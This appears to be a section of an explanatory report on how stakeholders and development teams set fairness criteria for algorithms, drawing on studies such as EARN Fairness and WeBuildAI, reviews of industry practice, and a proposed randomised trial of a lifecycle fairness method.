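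### Can lay people choose between criteria?

In the study behind *EARN Fairness*, 18 people with no background in AI judged a model that rates loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. Each spent an hour with software that explained eight fairness criteria through charts and individual cases, then ranked their three favourites.

| Criterion | What it requires | First choices |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional statistical parity | Equal approval rates among people who are alike in a relevant way, such as having the same kind of job | 7 |
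| Counterfactual fairness | The same prediction if the applicant's sex, age group or foreign-worker status were different | 6 |
| Consistency | Similar predictions for similar applicants | 5 |
| Equal opportunity | Equal true positive rates | 1 |
| Equal error rates | Equal true and false positive rates | 1 |
| Equal selection rates, equal false positive rates or predictive parity | As defined earlier | 0 |

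The choices add up to 20 because two people could not decide between counterfactual fairness and consistency. Nobody put equal selection rates first, although Curto and Comim would make them part of the minimum standard for every system. The most popular criterion resembles the conditional measure that Wachter and colleagues recommend. One participant noticed that credit history and employment depend partly on age, so this criterion can hide a disadvantage for the young by comparing people with the same history.

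Counterfactual fairness has a more serious weakness, because the software tested it by changing only a protected feature. Neither COMPAS nor the health-cost tool used race as an input, so both would have passed such a test for race. One participant noticed that changing protected features barely affected the predictions, even though age groups still fared differently.

The researchers then formed three teams with differing preferences and asked each for a unanimous decision, which all three reached within their hour. The first team voted out the least popular criteria and chose conditional statistical parity, with counterfactual fairness as a second check if somebody complained. Members of the second team all held to their own favourites, so they combined conditional statistical parity with both of the individual criteria. Two members dominated the debate in the third team, which chose the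 first team's two criteria in reverse order.

It is encouraging that all three teams reached agreement, but they mostly did so by adding criteria together. They never had to resolve the conflict between equal error rates and predictive parity, because every team had dropped both. Participants also had no loans of their own at stake, whereas representatives of groups A and B in the city's training scheme would know how many places each option gave their group. On average, participants would tolerate a gap of about nine percentage points between groups, close to the ten-point convention that Narla used, but individual answers ranged from zero to 30.

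In *I think this is fair*, by the same research group, 26 of the 30 participants judged the model by its outcomes, while the other four cared more about what information it used. Specialists who study this dataset usually examine sex, age and foreign-worker status. The 26 participants chose an average of six features to protect, and between them they chose all 20 available features except loan size. Fifteen wanted to check whether the model treated people differently for not giving a telephone number, which some considered irrelevant to creditworthiness. Ten of the 26 changed their priorities during the session, which supports Curto and Comim's case for repeated discussion, since a single survey may not capture what people think after reflection.

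In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, participants' criteria could include rules about how the model reached its decisions, such as a rule that foreign-worker status must count for less than credit history. Individual sessions lasted about 95 minutes, and when the software could not express an idea, a researcher wrote code for it during the session. At that rate, consulting 100 people would take a city almost 160 hours before any negotiation began.

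These studies show that lay people can make considered choices when given a lot of help. But all three used the same credit data and recruited some or all of their participants through a university's channels, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

### An algorithm that stakeholders helped to build

Lay people's choices have occasionally been built into an algorithm for a real organisation. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year's work with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers carry surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations such as food pantries. Staff chose recipients by hand, often for convenience, and 20% of recipients received 70% of the donations. Sending food to the nearest recipient saves driving but can leave poorer neighbourhoods with less, because donors are often in wealthier areas.

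Twenty-three participants began building the algorithm: three staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. Fifteen completed all the individual sessions.

1. Each participant chose between 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients, which differed in travel time, local poverty, weeks since the last donation and five other factors.
2. A program used these choices to estimate how much weight the participant gave to each factor.
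3. The participant also wrote a scoring rule by hand, compared it with the program's version on 50 new pairs, and kept whichever seemed closer to their own views. Ten people kept the program's version and five kept their own rule.
4. For each new donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients. A recipient earns the most points for a first place, one fewer for a second place, and so on, and the algorithm recommends those with the highest totals.

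Participants also decided how much each group's votes should count. According to *WeBuildAI*, they gave staff 46% on average, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. To see why these shares matter, suppose a donation could go to one of three recipients, X, Y or Z, and everyone within a group ranks them the same way.

| Group | Share of votes | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
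|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46% | X | Y | Z |
| Recipient organisations | 24% | Y | Z | X |
| Volunteers | 19% | X | Y | Z |
| Donors | 11% | Y | X | Z |

With 100 votes divided in these shares, X wins with 141 points against 135 for Y and 24 for Z. If each group had a quarter of the votes, Y would beat X by 150 to 125. Whoever sets the shares can therefore change who gets the food. Here the participants set them, and 13 of the 15 who gave an opinion wanted staff to have the most influence because staff knew the whole operation.

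When Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on past donations, it distributed food more equitably than the staff had, with no loss of efficiency. The test could not show whether volunteers would accept the trips the algorithm recommended. The people who eat the food did not take part, which would be a serious omission under the SAF process. Workers at the recipient organisations represented them, because the charity had no contact details for them and the researchers thought these people knew too little about the service.

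The research did contribute to a working system. In an undated account, *harnessing data for fairer food distribution*, Food Rescue Hero, the platform that 412 Food Rescue uses, traces a newer tool called Suggested Nonprofits to work with Lee. The tool removes recipients that are closed or cannot take the food, then favours those that are nearby or have not received a donation for a while. It uses this fixed ranking instead of a vote among stakeholders' models. It also leaves out local food insecurity because the figures are missing for some areas, although Lee and colleagues had defined equity as giving more to recipients in greater need. Food Rescue Hero quotes a dispatcher who finds the tool helpful, but gives no figures on how food distribution has changed.

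Such figures can be collected. Stanford University (2026) reports two field experiments on VolunteerMatch, a service that connects volunteers with organisations, in Dallas-Fort Worth and Southern California. A new algorithm, SmartSort, raised the number of opportunities that received at least one response by 8%, with no significant fall in total matches, and VolunteerMatch made it the default. The experiments tested an algorithm, not a way of involving people, so they are not evidence for participation. But they did measure who benefited once the system was in use, which the food project's published results do not show.

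### Consultation without the power to decide

WeBuildAI gave its participants unusual influence. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reviews 80 papers on AI systems designed with participatory methods and distinguishes four kinds of participation. Most projects only consulted people about their preferences. The other three kinds are including people in discussion of set options, collaborating with them on new options, and letting them own the process.

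| What happened | Projects |
|---|---|
| Participants helped shape the user interface | 80 of 80 |
| Participants helped shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 of 80 |
| Participants had a say in the model, its features, its objective or its thresholds | 8 of 80 |
| Participants could rule out using AI | 0 of 80 |
| Project leaders chose the participants | 74 of 80 |
| Community members took part throughout the project | 3 of 80 |
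| Among projects that asked people for preferences or values, those that did so only once | 57 of 68 |

Most fairness decisions are therefore out of participants' reach. A comment on screen layout will not change a label, a threshold or the decision to build. The reviewers found no cases of participants ruling out AI, partly because of how they chose their papers, since a project stopped at the start is unlikely to have produced a paper about designing an AI system. Still, Amsterdam's Participation Council asked the city to stop its welfare model, and the city went ahead.

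Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who had worked on such projects. Many wanted to give participants more power but lacked the time, money or permission. One admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but argued that this was better than nothing. Others used stand-ins for the people concerned, including models trained to make decisions on their behalf. This saves participants from voting on every case, but a model built from someone's past answers won't reflect later changes in their views.

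*The Right to AI* (2025) examines nine participatory projects and likewise finds that many share knowledge more than power. People often felt that late consultation was tokenistic because developers had already made the main decisions without them. The paper credits one medical project, designed with help from patients and clinicians, with reducing diagnostic bias. Participation may therefore help, but a few promising projects cannot show how often it does.

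### What development teams keep up

Even a good agreement needs a team to carry it out. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on fairness, privacy, transparency and related aims in companies. In the early studies, many practitioners had never tested a model for fairness, and some had discovered biases by accident. From 2023 onwards, more practitioners described regular tests, specialist staff and routine documentation. They also began to adapt fairness checklists to their own work, whereas teams in earlier studies rarely used them.

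*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) reports less encouraging results from interviews with 26 practitioners. Eleven had no fairness techniques in place, eleven used ordinary performance measures instead of fairness measures, and only three used explicit fairness metrics. Ordinary accuracy is a poor substitute, since the most accurate of the three candidate models for the training scheme misjudged 40% of disabled applicants. The interviewees included people in Asia and Africa, while most of the research that Deng and colleagues reviewed comes from the United States and Europe, so progress may be uneven across regions.

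Using a toolkit does not guarantee a sound assessment either. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) summarises interviews with 20 practitioners about fairness toolkits, and with 11 others about fitting these tools into their work. The practitioners wanted tools that were easier to use and explained the concepts better. Deng and colleagues describe how practitioners misuse toolkits when they lack knowledge. Some deleted sex from the data and assumed that this removed the bias. Others ran every metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked results to justify the model. ISO/IEC's rule that organisations must set their limits before testing would make such selective use of results harder.

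The obstacles that Deng and colleagues found affect almost every part of a lifecycle procedure.

| Obstacle | What practitioners reported | What it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | Model or product teams set the timetable, which leaves time for only a superficial check | Assessment at each stage |
| Staffing | Companies assign engineers to the main product first | Testing and repair |
| Demographic data | Limits on collecting it make it hard to recruit people from particular groups | Comparison of groups, and consultation |
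| Documentation | Nobody clearly owns it, and models change faster than the documents | Monitoring and later reviews |
| Authority | Review boards are rare, and often lack clear powers | Any decision to delay or stop a release |

More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give this work lower priority than other AI development. Managers often resist it when it would cost money or delay a launch, and start-ups find it especially hard to spare the time. Practitioners worry that documentation is becoming a box-ticking exercise. Regulation gives them a stronger argument with managers, sometimes before it takes effect, so the EU's postponement of its rules for high-risk systems may have weakened that argument for now.

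This research provides clear evidence that companies have more procedures than they used to, but much weaker evidence that their systems treat people more fairly as a result. Of the 161 studies, 106 relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. An interviewee can report that a checklist was useful without knowing whether it changed anyone's chance of getting a loan. Deng and colleagues want researchers to move from cataloguing these problems to testing remedies in the field.

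### A trial of a lifecycle method

The most informative trial would randomly assign comparable projects to a lifecycle method or to ordinary practice, then follow the people their systems affect. VolunteerMatch could switch to a new algorithm one region at a time, but a lifecycle method starts before there is an algorithm, so researchers would have to recruit projects before anyone had chosen a label. A trial of the SAF process might run as follows.

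1. Researchers recruit public agencies that plan to use models to allocate training, housing or care, and pair projects with similar tasks and populations.
2. They toss a coin to decide which project in each pair uses the SAF process. Paired projects belong to different agencies, so that staff don't carry the method from one to the other.
3. Both projects get the same extra money and time. Otherwise, a better result might come from the larger budget.
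4. Stakeholders in the SAF projects get a written right to stop development.
5. Before any system is released, independent evaluators publish the list of outcomes they will measure, including selection rates, error rates and predictive values for each group.
6. The evaluators measure these outcomes for two years after release, including after each retraining.

The evaluators would need a common outcome, such as employment a year later, rather than each team's own label, because the process might change that label. If one city predicted who would finish a course and another predicted who would finish if given childcare, equal error rates would mean different things in each. The evaluators would also need outcomes for a few low-scoring applicants, admitted at random.

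The analysis would have to include projects that stakeholders stopped. Suppose they stopped the ten worst of 40 SAF projects. If the researchers compared only the remaining 30 with all 40 ordinary projects, the SAF systems would look fairer even if the process had improved none of them. The researchers should also count what happened to applicants in the other ten places under whatever replaced the model, such as caseworkers or a lottery.

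A trial like this would be large. Suppose the gap in false negative rates between groups averages ten percentage points under ordinary practice, and varies between projects with a standard deviation of eight. To have an 80% chance of detecting a method that halves the gap, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 8² ÷ 5² ≈ 40

projects in each arm, or 80 in total. Close matching within pairs could reduce that number. Few cities run so many comparable projects, so a national government or a group of cities would probably have to organise the trial.

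A smaller experiment could test one step of the process within weeks. Researchers could give 80 teams the same health records and ask each to design a tool for choosing patients who need extra care. Half the teams, chosen at random, would meet patients and nurses before deciding what their model should predict. The researchers would then count how many teams in each half chose to predict illness instead of cost, and compare the patients their models selected.
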